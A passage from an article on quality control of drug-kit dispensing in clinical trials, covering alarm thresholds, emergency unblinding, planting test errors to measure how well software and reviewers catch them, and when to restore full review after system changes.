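Sites can also reduce the number of night-time decisions. According to Zhang and colleagues, the Beijing hospital's refrigerators must stay between 2 and 8 °C, but their alarms go off outside 3 to 7 °C and alert staff by text message and telephone. Staff can then act before an excursion happens, so nobody has to judge whether the drug is still good. The narrower range also means more alarms for a team of four full-time and four part-time staff.

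The lithium trial used a hospital toxicology unit with a 24-hour telephone line for emergency unblinding, and printed the number on the drug packs and on cards that patients carried. If a doctor from outside the trial called, the unit would first try to reach the research team to verify the request. This check prevents some needless unblinding, but the unit must be allowed to unblind if nobody on the team answers.

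### Measuring the reviewers

A sponsor can't judge its reviewers by the errors they find, because it doesn't know how many they missed. Drapeau suggests planting known errors to see what share the reviewers catch. The planted cases must use dummy kits and patients so that no real drug can go out by mistake.

Teams can measure what share of errors the software flags by planting test errors before it sorts the cases. To measure what share reviewers catch, they can plant errors directly among the flagged cases.

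The number of planted errors needs to be fairly large. If the software flags 40 of 50, the estimate is 80 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 66 to 90 per cent. The lower end is just under two thirds, the detection rate at which the advantage in the worked example disappears. If the software flags 80 of 100, the interval narrows to 71 to 87 per cent. If reviewers catch 45 of 50, the interval is 78 to 97 per cent.

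Adding 10 planted errors to the 500 flagged cases also raises the share of cases with an error from 0.8 to 2.7 per cent, which probably helps reviewers stay alert. The measured detection rate may therefore be a little higher than it would be without planted errors, so a sponsor that stops planting them should not assume that the rate will hold.

A second reviewer can find mistaken overrides by judging a random sample of overridden flags without seeing the first reviewer's decision. Jeong and colleagues had two pharmacists judge every alert independently. At one hospital, the pharmacists considered 78 per cent of the alerts relevant but only 26 per cent useful, where "useful" meant that the alert led to a closer review and informed a decision. Such a result suggests changing the flags rather than retraining the reviewers.

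Time per case is easy to collect but can be misleading. If the median falls from ten minutes to two, reviewers may have become more skilled or may have stopped reading the records. Checking how many of the planted errors they catch can show which happened, because detection will hold up if they are more skilled and fall if they have stopped reading. People often rush because they are under pressure. In *Health Information Technology Use and Patient Safety* (2019), a survey of pharmacists in Nebraska, a third had been involved in at least one error in the previous six months, and most of the problems they described stemmed from workload.

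These results should not become targets for individual reviewers. A reviewer whose pay depends on speed will approve more cases, and one who fears punishment for a missed error will block too many good kits.

### When to reduce review and when to restore it

A new system should start with more review than it will eventually need. In the first month, a sponsor could check every decision and see how many of the errors it finds were flagged. About five errors a month are too few to show how reliably errors are flagged, so the sponsor should also plant some. It can move to reviewing only flagged cases and a random sample once clearly more than two thirds of the planted errors are flagged and reviewers catch most of the planted errors they see.

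If reviewers catch no errors for a month, the sponsor should find out why before reducing review further. In the worked example, reviewers catch an average of 3.6 errors a month, so if errors occur independently, the chance of a month with none caught is about 3 per cent. Such a month could mean that the software has improved, but it could also mean that the flags have stopped working or that reviewers have stopped looking.

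Full review should resume for decisions affected by changes such as a protocol amendment that alters doses, new stability limits, a software update or a connection to a new depot. In the draft Annex 22, PIC/S and EMA also want companies to monitor a trained model's performance regularly to detect changes in the surrounding system. The draft's example is a change in lighting, which could affect a camera that reads labels.

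Full review after a change doesn't have to last long. Checking the first 300 decisions takes 15 hours at three minutes each. If the change causes errors in 1 per cent of decisions, there is a 95 per cent chance that those 300 include at least one. If the check finds a fault, the sponsor should correct the rule and rerun it on past decisions, since some affected patients may still have the wrong kits at home.
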